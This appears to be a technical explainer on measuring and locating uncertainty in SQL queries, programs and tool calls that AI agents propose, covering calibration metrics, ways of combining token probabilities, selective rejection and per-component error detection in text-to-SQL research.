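# Locating uncertainty inside structured actions that an AI agent proposes to execute

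## Requests, programs and tool calls

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. It often does this by writing a query to look something up in a database, a short program to work something out, or a tool call to change a calendar. A tool call names a function in another piece of software and supplies a value for each of that function's inputs. Queries, programs and tool calls are all structured actions, which are outputs with a fixed grammar or schema that a machine can execute. Because a structured action has parts, one part can be doubtful while the rest is sound.

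Semantic parsing is the task of translating a request in ordinary language into a formal expression that a machine can execute. Text-to-SQL is the branch whose output is SQL, the standard language for querying databases that store data in tables. Tool calling is a newer name for much the same task. Researchers have studied confidence closely in semantic parsing partly because its outputs are easier to grade. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) observe in *Calibrated Interpretation* that a program has a restricted vocabulary and known syntax, and anyone can run it and check the result, whereas a translation or summary may be good in many ways.

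Most of the field's short history can be told through four datasets. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, which pairs 80,654 questions with simple queries, each over a single Wikipedia table. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has 10,181 questions over 200 databases with several tables each, and many of the questions need nested queries. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) added conversation with SMCalFlow, which contains 41,517 dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people, with a program for each user turn. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 large databases with untidy, realistic contents. Over this period, the systems changed from networks constrained by a grammar to produce valid output to general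 language models that follow instructions, a shift that *ReToolSQL* (2026) traces from Spider to BIRD.

### Trees of components

One of the WikiSQL tables lists players whom Canadian Football League (CFL) teams drafted, with columns for team, player, position and college. The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" In standard SQL the query reads:

```sql
SELECT COUNT("CFL Team") FROM CFLDraft WHERE College = 'York'
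```

Before running this line, a database turns it into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the components nest:

```
SELECT
├── COUNT
│   └── column: CFL Team
├── FROM
│   └── table: CFLDraft
└── WHERE
    └── =
        ├── column: College
        └── value: 'York'
```

A component is any separately meaningful part of the action. Here the components include the operator COUNT, the column it counts, the table, and the condition with its column and value. The database evaluates the tree and returns the number 2. If the column Player replaced College, the database would still return a number, presumably 0, since no player is named just York. The tree is also a better guide to meaning than the text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a search for males over 18, where the age condition can come before or after the gender condition without changing the result.

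A longer query can contain another query. Yu and colleagues discuss a request for the ids of the employees who report to John. The inner query looks up John's id, and the outer query returns everyone whose manager has that id. If the company employs two Johns, only the inner query's condition is uncertain.

Programs have the same shape. For "When is the next retreat?" Andreas and colleagues give this translation:

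```
start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='retreat', start=after(now()))))
```

From the inside out, the program takes the current time, describes an event named "retreat" that starts later, finds that event and returns its start time. Andreas and colleagues draw such programs as graphs because later turns in a conversation can reuse a piece, but a tree is close enough for a single request. The programs are often much bigger than the requests. In SMCalFlow, the median user turn is about 8 words long and the median program contains 40 function calls, so a single error could be in many places.

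### A tool and its schema

A tool call is usually a flatter tree. The developer of the tool publishes a schema, which lists the parameters, their types and which of them a call must include. The schema below describes an imaginary calendar tool, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting language models to outside software:

```json
{
  "name": "reschedule_meeting",
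  "description": "Move an existing meeting to a new date and time",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "attendee": { "type": "string", "description": "Full name of the other person" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "New date, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "time": { "type": "string", "description": "New start time, 24-hour clock" },
      "notify": { "type": "boolean", "description": "Whether to email the attendee" }
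    },
    "required": ["attendee", "date", "time"]
  }
}
```

The tool's name is the root of the tree, and each argument (the value for one named parameter) is a branch. A call must include the first three arguments, but `notify` is optional. Some branches are large. One of the protocol's sample tools, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a query, so the query argument alone can contain a complete SQL tree.

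The model only writes the call. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application receives the call, runs its own code with those arguments and sends the result back to the model. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, so `date` will be a string and no required argument will be missing, but the string may still hold the wrong date.

Making a parameter required can also lead a model to guess its value when the request doesn't supply it. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, if a user asks "What's the weather?" without giving a location, Claude Opus models are much more likely to notice that it is missing and ask for it, while Claude Sonnet models may fill in a plausible place. The resulting call doesn't show whether the location was guessed or came from the user.

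### One call, four arguments

Suppose that in the week of 7 December 2026 a user types "Move my meeting with Alex to Friday afternoon", and the agent proposes this call:

```
reschedule_meeting(attendee="Alex Chen", date="2026-12-11", time="15:00", notify=true)
```

Suppose too that the agent can attach a confidence to each argument. The numbers here are imaginary, and no model produced them.

| Argument | Words in the request | Value in the call | Confidence |
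|---|---|---|---|
| attendee | "Alex" | Alex Chen | 0.60 |
| date | "Friday" | 2026-12-11 | 0.98 |
| time | "afternoon" | 15:00 | 0.90 |
| notify | (none) | true | 0.99 |

Scores like these would make sense if the user's calendar held meetings with two different Alexes. "Friday" refers to one date. "Afternoon" covers several hours, and 15:00 is a reasonable choice, but the user didn't specify it. The user also didn't ask to notify anyone, though most people who move a meeting want the other person to know.

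In this example, the right-hand column of the table shows which component is doubtful. A real system has to produce those scores itself, and they may be wrong. The system also has to decide what to do about the doubt. It could execute the call anyway, or abstain, which means declining to execute any of it. It could also ask a targeted question ("Which Alex do you mean?") and keep the other three arguments, as interactive parsers do.

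These scores cover only the components that the model wrote, so a step it left out has no score. Andreas and colleagues sorted 100 of their model's mistakes by hand and found 21 in which the program left out some step of the request, such as a search condition.

### Why a clean run proves little

The machine executes the whole action regardless of its confidence scores, so the attendee at 0.60 goes through with the date at 0.98. Execution catches some mistakes. If a user asks what is on the calendar for February 30, the date function in Andreas and colleagues' system raises an error, which stops evaluation and lets the agent ask for another date. Model Context Protocol also has error messages for unknown tools, malformed calls and bad values, such as a departure date in the past. These checks all depend on the value being impossible. But Alex Chen exists and has a meeting, so the call succeeds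 and moves the wrong meeting. The wrong person also gets an email about it because `notify` is true, so the argument with the highest confidence of the four makes the error in the lowest-confidence one more harmful.

Zhong and colleagues trained their model with a reward of −2 for an invalid query, −1 for a valid query that returned a wrong result, and +1 for a correct result. They could identify wrong results by comparing them with the result of a reference query. An agent handling a live request has no reference query, so it can't easily tell a wrong table of results from a right one.

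Human experts miss such errors too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the reference answers of two benchmarks. Much of each query in their examples is right. One question in Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider, asks about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The reference query passes the two numbers in that order to a function that expects longitude first. It runs without error but searches around a point in north-western Ukraine instead of one in the Persian Gulf. A question in BIRD asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten.

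Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers. Their definition of an error includes ambiguous questions as well as faulty queries, so these percentages are not rates of wrong SQL. Many problems remained in BIRD even though its team had two annotators write each query independently and sent disagreements to experts. These errors also make accuracy figures based on the benchmarks' answers less reliable. After the auditors corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the measured accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%.

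An error in a read-only query puts a wrong number in somebody's report, which they may not notice. Other actions are harder to undo. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) is concerned with robots as well as digital assistants, and it defines safety strictly, as rejecting a wrong program before it runs. Under the protocol's guidance, a human should always be able to deny a tool call. That helps, but a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves the user to find which of the four arguments is wrong.

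### Measuring doubt

Any measure of confidence requires a judgment of what was correct, commonly made by exact match or execution accuracy. Exact match compares the predicted program with the reference program, so it rejects `x > 0 AND x < 5` when the reference is `x < 5 AND x > 0`, even though the two are equivalent. Execution accuracy is the share of examples on which the predicted query and the reference query return the same result. It can count a wrong query as correct, because two different queries can return the same result by chance, most easily when both return nothing. Yu and colleagues also score queries component by component, which comes closest to what the meeting example needs.

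Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely an item is to be right. Program-level confidence is one score for the whole action, and component-level confidence is a separate score for each part. Both often start from the probabilities the model gives to tokens, the fragments of text it produces one at a time. These probabilities can be combined in several ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, items with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the items into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the items:

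ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of items in bin i and n is the total. Take 200 arguments in two bins. In one bin are 120 arguments with an average confidence of 0.95, and 108 of them are right, which is 0.90. The other bin has 80 arguments with an average confidence of 0.60, and 56 of them are right, or 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Many papers multiply by 100 and report 7.

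Well-calibrated scores can still fail to locate the doubtful part of an action. A system that is right 82% of the time could give every argument a score of 0.82. Its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show whether Alex or Friday was more doubtful. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the scores rank a randomly chosen wrong item as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends only on order, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

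When a system acts on its confidence scores, coverage is the share of requests on which it acts, and risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme deliberately sampled 100 SMCalFlow predictions with confidence below 0.6. Executing all of them gave a coverage of 1.00 and a risk of 0.67. Rejecting every program that scored under 0.40 reduced coverage to 0.32 and risk to 0.50. The number of wrong programs that ran fell from 67 to 16, but the rule also rejected 17 of the 33 correct programs. Such losses are hard to avoid because a cut-off on program-level confidence can only keep or drop a whole action, so it would drop the date, the time and the notification along with the wrong Alex.

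## Confidence in tokens, arguments and whole programs

A language model writes a structured action one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one of them to the output, and repeats the process with that token included. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

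Here x is everything in the prompt, including the request and the schema, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the action. The formula doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor is conditioned on the tokens before it. It gives the probability that the model will write this exact string, but the user cares about the probability that the string is right. Most of the research on program-level confidence is about estimating the second probability from the first.

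### Four ways to combine the numbers

Four common rules combine token probabilities p₁ to pₙ into one score. The table applies them to the meeting example, treating each argument as a single token.

| Rule | Formula | Meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.524 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 3.47 / 4 = 0.868 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.524^(1/4) = 0.851 |
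| Minimum | smallest pₜ | 0.60 |

The product has the most direct meaning. If each probability were accurate, the chance that all four arguments are right would be 0.524. But the product shrinks as an action gets longer. Ten arguments at 0.95 each have a product of 0.599, so a long call with no weak arguments can score about as badly as a short call with one weak argument. The geometric mean, also called the length-normalised probability, corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product of n probabilities.

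Easy tokens also inflate both means. A real call contains braces, quotation marks and parameter names, most of which the schema makes nearly certain. Adding 16 such tokens with a probability of 1 to the meeting example raises the arithmetic mean to 0.974 and the geometric mean to 0.968, although the doubt about Alex is as large as before. The product and the minimum don't change, but the minimum depends only on the least probable token. Four arguments at 0.60 would have the same minimum as the meeting call, but a product of only 0.13.

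None of these scores indicates where the uncertainty is. If all four arguments had a probability of 0.851, the product and the geometric mean would be the same, but no argument would stand out. A system that uses the minimum can at least record which token produced it.

### From tokens to an argument

An argument usually takes several tokens. Even the SQL keyword SELECT is three tokens in BART, a language model from 2019. "Alex Chen" might be two. Since both candidates are called Alex, the first token could have a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.61. Their product is about 0.60, but their arithmetic mean is 0.80, which makes the argument look much safer. To score arguments separately, a system has to group the tokens by the value they belong to and then apply one of the four rules within each group.

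The probabilities of later tokens are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the calendar tool also required the attendee's email address. Once the model had written "Alex Chen", it would give Chen's address a probability close to 1, whichever Alex the user meant. That high probability is therefore not evidence that the name is right.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found an extreme version of this in mathematics. Their models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. On GSMHard, the hardest of three question sets, Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, and the mean probability of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 62. This and all the calibration errors below are multiplied by 100. The model's own wrong reasoning had made its answer look nearly certain.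 Taking the mean over the whole response reduced the error to 46, and the geometric mean reduced it to 32, probably because it is more sensitive to occasional improbable steps. The mean over the whole response was better calibrated than the mean over the answer in all 15 combinations of model and question set. An agent that reasons before it writes a tool call may well have the same problem. If it settles on Alex Chen while reasoning, the call only copies the name, so the probabilities inside the call will look high.

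Probability can also be too low as a measure of confidence in an expression's meaning, because a model may split it among equivalent ways of writing the expression. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to `x > 0 AND x < 5` and 0.4 to the equivalent `x < 5 AND x > 0`. The shared meaning has a probability of 0.9, but whichever version the model writes will score 0.5 or less.

Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, correct for this by "folding", or adding together, the probabilities of interchangeable variants. They fold upper and lower case, synonyms such as `!=` and `<>`, and, where it is safe, conditions or columns in a different order. They also leave out tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and the optional word AS. The resulting score did best among the methods they compared on Spider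 and BIRD, with four language models. These rules cover only small, local variants, so they miss larger differences, such as a join in one query and a nested query in another that returns the same rows.

### The 2022 benchmark

*Calibrated Interpretation*, by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, was the first large study of calibration in semantic parsing. Its models were small by current standards. They trained versions of T5 and BART, two general text models with between 60 and 770 million parameters, and MISO, a parser that predicts the nodes and edges of a graph instead of text. They also tested CodeGen, a family of code models with up to 16 billion parameters, giving it only five similar examples before each request. Two of the datasets were dialogues with a digital assistant (SMCalFlow and TreeDST), and two were text-to-SQL (Spider and its conversational counterpart, CoSQL).

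Individual tokens are hard to score once a program departs from the reference, because it is unclear which token should come next. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme avoided this problem with teacher forcing. At each position, they gave the model the correct preceding tokens and checked only its next choice. In the meeting example, they would insert the right Alex and then check which date the model picked. This measures each step without interference from earlier mistakes, but in real use the model has to continue from those mistakes. For whole programs, they let the model write everything itself and used the minimum token probability as its confidence.

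At the token level, the models were well calibrated on the SMCalFlow dialogues and overconfident on Spider's SQL. The smallest T5 had a calibration error of 1.27 on SMCalFlow and 7.64 on Spider. Spider has far fewer training examples (7,794, against 108,753), but that explains little of the gap, since training the same model on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples raised its error to 2.40. On Spider, the models' confidence tended to rise as questions became less like those in training. On SMCalFlow, confidence fell on unfamiliar requests, roughly in line with the models' accuracy.

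Some of the overconfidence on SQL came from the grading. Under exact match, a query with single quotation marks failed if the reference had double ones. When the researchers ran the queries and compared their results instead, T5-base looked much less overconfident. One Spider question asks for "the number of different series names and contents". BART-large counted the series names and listed the contents, which is a fair reading, but the reference query counts both.

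For whole programs, the choice between the minimum and the mean mattered a great deal. These are the calibration errors on SMCalFlow:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 18.01 | 8.29 |
| BART-large | 16.85 | 6.23 |
| MISO | 5.49 | 5.57 |

A program contains many tokens that are easy to predict, so averaging confidence over all of them hides the low confidence in a hard one. MISO, which doesn't write out the program's text, did about equally well with or without the mean.

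T5-large was better calibrated than the smallest T5 at the token level, so its token error on these dialogues was below 1.27, but its error for whole programs was 8.29 even with the better rule. One reason for the gap is that token calibration is measured with teacher forcing, which removes the effect of earlier mistakes. Another is that token-level ECE is an average over all tokens, most of which are trivial. If 5 tokens in every 100 carry the content and the model is overconfident by 20 points on those, they add only 1 point to the ECE.

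Small errors also accumulate. Suppose every token in a set of 40-token programs has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, so the tokens are perfectly calibrated. If mistakes are independent, only 67% of the programs will be right. The product of the token confidences is also 0.67, but their mean and minimum are both 0.99. If the mistakes cluster in a few difficult programs, more than 67% of the programs will be right and the product will be too low. The amount of clustering depends on the model and the task, so no fixed rule for combining token confidences will be calibrated for all of them.

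### Rescaling a program's score

One remedy is to learn from examples how a score relates to accuracy. This requires a set of programs that someone has already marked right or wrong, and that the model didn't see in training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to them. It converts a score s to log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and computes

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁z))

where w₀ and w₁ are the weights that best fit the marked examples. With imaginary weights of −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.43. Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative that fits a staircase which never goes down. Platt scaling with a positive w₁ keeps the programs in the same order, so it can repair calibration but leaves the AUC exactly where it was.

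Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, used rescaling to compare the four rules fairly. GPT-4 and CodeS, a smaller model specialised for SQL, wrote queries for 31 databases from Spider and BIRD. Several models then supplied probabilities for the tokens of each finished query, so the model that scored a query was often not the one that wrote it. The researchers also tried a self-check, in which a prompt asks a model whether the query is correct and the score is the probability of a "correct" reply. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, and ECE measured after Platt scaling, the results were:

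| Score | AUC, Spider | ECE, Spider | AUC, BIRD | ECE, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 79.7% | 11.3 | 74.7% | 8.1 |
| Minimum | 65.5% | 13.1 | 65.5% | 7.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60.3% | 13.6 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Geometric mean | 58.0% | 13.7 | 69.2% | 6.7 |
| Self-check | 80.4% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 8.0 |

The product had the highest AUC of the four rules on both datasets, as it did with the other three scoring models. Its ECE on BIRD was slightly worse than that of the two means, but it separated right queries from wrong ones much better. The self-check needs a capable model. With Llama 3.1 8B its AUC on Spider was 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing, while the product of the same model's token probabilities reached 78.5%.

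Entezari Maleki and colleagues also found that the product did best among scores that used every token. They found the arithmetic mean the most stable rule, but their mean covers only the tokens that remain after filtering and folding, when few trivial ones are left to dilute it.

A curve fitted on some databases may not suit others. Ramachandran and Sarawagi fitted the curve on one set of databases and tested it on others, accepting only queries with a rescaled product above 0.9. In several Spider databases every accepted query was right, but in one, World 1, only 73% were. On BIRD the same cut-off accepted only 2.8% of the correct queries. Fitting the curve on examples from the same database raised this to 8.7%, but the share of accepted queries that were right fell from 73% to 65%. A company that installs a text-to-SQL system on its own database would therefore benefit from first marking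 some of its own queries as right or wrong.

### Rejection by entropy

The minimum depends only on the probability of the token that the model chose. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose "Chen" has a probability of 0.60. If one other surname has the remaining 0.40, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If forty other surnames have 0.01 each, it is 2.15. The minimum would be 0.60 in both cases.

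In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) scored each query by its highest token entropy and trained classifiers to accept or reject whole queries based on that score. The classifier that did best on average fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones, and rejects a query when its score more likely belongs to the second group. Three of the four test sets came from a cleaned-up version of Spider, and each differed from the training data by having new databases, new query structures or longer queries. The fourth, EHRSQL, has questions about hospital records, including some that the database can't answer.

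With the 3-billion-parameter T5 on new databases, about 71 of every 100 queries were correct. The classifier rejected about 24 of the 29 wrong queries but also 44 of the 71 correct ones, so coverage was about 32% and risk fell from 29% to about 17%. The classifier did much better on the hospital questions. The same model again got about 71 in 100 right, and the classifier rejected 26 of the wrong queries and 9 of the correct ones, leaving coverage at 65% and risk at about 4%. The hospital test set is closer to its training data. It also has the unanswerable questions, which the classifiers caught more easily than wrong queries for answerable questions.

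The classifier did worst on new query structures. With one version of Llama 3 8B, it rejected every correct query and still missed 4% of the wrong ones. Somov and Tutubalina expected the classifier to reject wrong queries with more confidence when the queries were long or used many tables and columns, but they found no such pattern.

These classifiers use only the height of the highest entropy and throw away its position, which the system could record at no extra cost.

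### Agreement among samples

Treating the least certain token as the likely error may not work. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (Hasson and Guo, 2025) found token probabilities no better than chance at picking out the wrong parts of a query. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead generate 20 queries for the same question, ten by random sampling and ten by beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs. The most probable query becomes the answer. They split it into clauses and count how many of the 20 queries contain each one.

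In one example from Spider, the answer selects a shipment's id when it should select an invoice number. That SELECT clause has a frequency of 0.15, so the model usually wrote something else there. The frequencies are component-level scores, but Liu and colleagues use them to improve a program-level score. They extend Platt scaling from one input to many, with a weight for each:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ))

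The inputs s₁ to sₘ are the clause frequencies and the query's own probability. The table compares the raw probability, ordinary Platt scaling and the extended version. The first two share one AUC because Platt scaling can't change it.

| Model and dataset | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, with frequencies | AUC, raw or Platt | AUC, with frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Spider | 16.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 72.0% | 77.9% |
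| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 41.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 17.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 23.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from Platt scaling, which needs no extra samples. But on BIRD, Platt scaling gave most of Llama 8B's queries a score of about 0.3, close to the model's overall accuracy of about 36%. Such scores are well calibrated but nearly useless for deciding which queries to run. Using the clause frequencies spread the scores out. The score for a long, correct query that T5 generated about pilots who had flown one of two aircraft rose from 0.28 to 0.93, while the score for a wrong query about receipts that include both cake and cookies fell from 0.61 to 0.15. These were among the largest changes. The average gain in AUC was about 5 points, and it required generating 20 queries instead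 of one.

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions and scored the most common one, which was right 45% of the time. The size of the largest group of identical queries predicted correctness with an AUC of 67.5%, and the average log-probability, which ranks queries in the same order as the geometric mean, had an AUC of 66.9%. Whether the query ran and returned any rows was exactly as good as guessing. Agreement did worst on the simpler queries, where the samples were often unanimous and wrong. Richardson didn't test the product of the token probabilities, which beat the geometric mean in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's comparison, so token probabilities may predict correctness slightly better than 66.9% suggests.

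*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, concludes that methods based on token probabilities are generally better calibrated and better at ranking than methods that see only the output. Richardson's results suggest the opposite for one output-only method, which shows another model the question, the schema and the query and asks whether the query is right. Its AUC was 77.0% with GPT-4o and 77.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't expose token probabilities, so Richardson asked Claude for a score from 0 to 100. The two models often made different mistakes, and combining and rescaling their scores gave an AUC of 82.2% and an ECE of 3.1.

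Asking the model that wrote a query to review it was far less useful. After one round of revision, GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of its queries, and 47% of them were right. A separate judge can also be too weak. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the AUC was only 67.7%, so a system built on a leading model would probably need a judge of similar strength.

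## Detecting which part of a query is wrong

A score for a whole query can show users that something is wrong, but they still have to find the fault themselves. To find it for them, a system needs a score for each component. Before training or testing such scores, researchers have to decide what makes a single component wrong. They can check a whole query by running it and comparing its result with the reference query's, but they can't check a column name this way because it has no result of its own.

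### Comparing two trees

Hasson and Guo discuss a query that should add up the salaries in each department. The model joined the right tables and grouped the rows by department name, but it added up `employee.wage` when the correct column is `employee.salary`. Everything else is right. The query's tree looks like this:

```
SELECT
├── column: department.name
├── SUM
│   └── column: employee.wage
├── FROM
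│   └── table: department
├── JOIN
│   ├── table: employee
│   └── =
│       ├── column: department.id
│       └── column: employee.department_id
└── GROUP BY
    └── column: department.name
```

An anonymous 2024 paper, which Hasson and Guo describe, labelled components by subtree hashing. Each component gets a hash, a short code computed from the component and everything beneath it, and counts as right if the same code occurs in the reference tree. The code for `SUM(employee.wage)` differs from the code for `SUM(employee.salary)`, so SUM counts as wrong, and so does SELECT above it. In a deeply nested query, one wrong column would make every component on the path up to the root count as wrong, even though only the column would need to change.

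Hasson and Guo's own algorithm starts with every component marked wrong, then compares the two trees from the root down. If two components and everything beneath them are equivalent, it removes the marks from the whole branch and goes no deeper. Otherwise it keeps the mark and compares each child with each child on the other side. Here the two SELECTs differ, so the algorithm moves on to their children. The FROM, JOIN and GROUP BY branches all have a match, and so does `department.name`. The SUM branches and the columns inside them don't match.

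The algorithm also matches components that are equivalent but not identical. `a = b` matches `b = a`, and `a > b` matches `b < a`. Columns match if they have the same name and belong to the same table, even if the queries use different aliases (temporary short names for tables). If the model had written `employee AS e` and then `e.department_id`, the algorithm would look up `e`, find `employee`, and accept the match. Values and function names have to match exactly.

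Two clean-up steps follow. The first applies to containers, which are SELECT, FROM, WHERE, the equals sign and a few other components. The algorithm clears a container's mark when only its contents are wrong, so it clears SELECT. The second step, a global pass, searches the whole reference tree for an equivalent of each component still marked wrong, and clears the mark if it finds one. This pass is needed because the earlier comparisons can mark correct components as wrong. For example, `department.name` matches its counterpart, but a second comparison, with the SUM branch, marks it wrong again. Hasson and Guo used 13 small query pairs to design the algorithm, and 5 of those pairs would get the wrong labels without the global pass.

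That should leave only `employee.wage`. Taken literally, though, the published rules also leave SUM marked, because the list of containers doesn't include functions and the reference tree has no equivalent of `SUM(employee.wage)`. Hasson and Guo criticise hashing for the same fault, although here the marking stops at SUM instead of reaching the root.

The global pass can also mark wrong parts of a query as correct. Suppose the question is "Which teams hosted York?" and the reference query is `SELECT home FROM matches WHERE away = 'York'`. The model writes `SELECT away FROM matches WHERE home = 'York'`, which lists the teams that York hosted. Both columns occur somewhere in the reference, and SELECT, WHERE and the equals sign are containers, so the algorithm would flag no errors.

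### Omissions and faulty references

The algorithm labels only the components of the query that the model wrote, so it can't mark a WHERE clause that the model left out. Hasson and Guo accept this limit because their detector assigns a probability to each component, and a missing clause has no component to receive one. A sales query without its date filter could therefore have every component marked right even though it adds up the sales of every year. Omissions made up about a fifth of the parser mistakes that Andreas and colleagues sorted by hand.

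Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *EXPO-SQL* against comparing a query with the reference text, since many different queries return the same result. They instead run the model's query one clause at a time, in the order in which a database evaluates clauses, and record how each clause changes the table of results. If the final table lacks rows that the reference result has, they blame the clauses that removed rows. A correct WHERE clause can therefore be blamed along with a faulty HAVING clause, because both remove rows. The labels still helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded separately for each clause reached 71.3% accuracy on BIRD, against 68.5% when every clause in a query received the same reward. But the method needs the reference result, so it can't check a live query.

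All these labels also depend on the reference being correct. If the reference has the wrong column and the model chose the right one, the alignment algorithm marks the model's choice as wrong. Jin and Zhu found annotation errors in more than half of their BIRD sample. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked two SQL experts to judge answers to questions from Spider-Realistic, a 508-question variant of Spider, and estimated that 17.5% of its reference queries are defective. Where the experts agreed, labels based on execution matched their verdict on only 74–80% of answers.

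### A detector that checks the schema

A live query has no reference, so a detector has to predict the labels from the information available. Hasson and Guo describe each component with 72 features. Some give its type, its depth in the tree and its parent's type. Others record whether a column exists in the schema, whether its table is available at that point in the query, and whether an unqualified name could refer to several tables. If a name isn't in the schema, another feature measures how many letters separate it from the nearest name that is. Other features flag common mistakes, such as comparing a number with text, or mixing a total and an ordinary column without a GROUP BY.

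The classifier uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. OmniSQL-7B, an open model specialised for SQL, wrote the queries for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. In the first experiment, Hasson and Guo trained the classifier on 80% of the questions about each of the 11 databases and tested it on the rest. In the second, they tested it on three databases left out of training. The last three columns of the table give AUC. An identifier is a bare name, which sits beneath the column or table it names, and a literal is a fixed value such as 'York'.

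| Component | Share of components | Labelled wrong | Detector, same databases | Detector, new databases | Token probabilities, same databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 13.07% | 76.51% | 69.46% | 49.07% |
| Identifier | 40.06% | 9.74% | 63.91% | 50.43% | 51.42% |
| Column | 15.25% | 8.32% | 56.92% | 45.48% | 49.29% |
| Literal | 5.99% | 10.35% | 69.59% | 58.91% | 42.44% |
| Table | 5.73% | 4.66% | 48.25% | 52.61% | 49.63% |
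| Table alias | 4.90% | 6.61% | 61.48% | 51.43% | 54.18% |

The overall AUC of 76.51% is higher than the AUC for any of the five types. This can happen when some types are wrong more often than others and the detector is good at telling the types apart. The five types make up about 72% of components, and about 9% of them are wrong. The remaining 28%, which include functions, joins and sorting, must be wrong about 24% of the time to give the overall error rate of 13.07%. Ranking components by these two error rates alone would give an AUC of about 65%, so more than half of the detector's advantage over guessing could come from component type.

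The labels may exaggerate the difference in error rates between types. Under the published rules, SUM counts as wrong whenever its contents are wrong. If other functions are labeled the same way, functions will have high error rates even when the model chose the right function.

For a targeted question, comparisons between parts of the same type usually matter most. To ask about a column, a system has to identify which column is doubtful, and the fact that functions are wrong more often than columns doesn't help. Given one wrong column and one right one, the detector ranks the wrong one as more doubtful only 57% of the time, and on new databases it does slightly worse than guessing.

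One likely reason is that none of the features Hasson and Guo describe uses the user's question. If the employee table has both a `wage` and a `salary` column, and both hold numbers, the schema checks can't determine which one the user meant. If there is no `wage` column, the detector can detect the mistake, but the database would also reject the query. Such obvious mistakes are rare with newer models. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ErrorLLM* that only about 3% of wrong queries caused an execution error.

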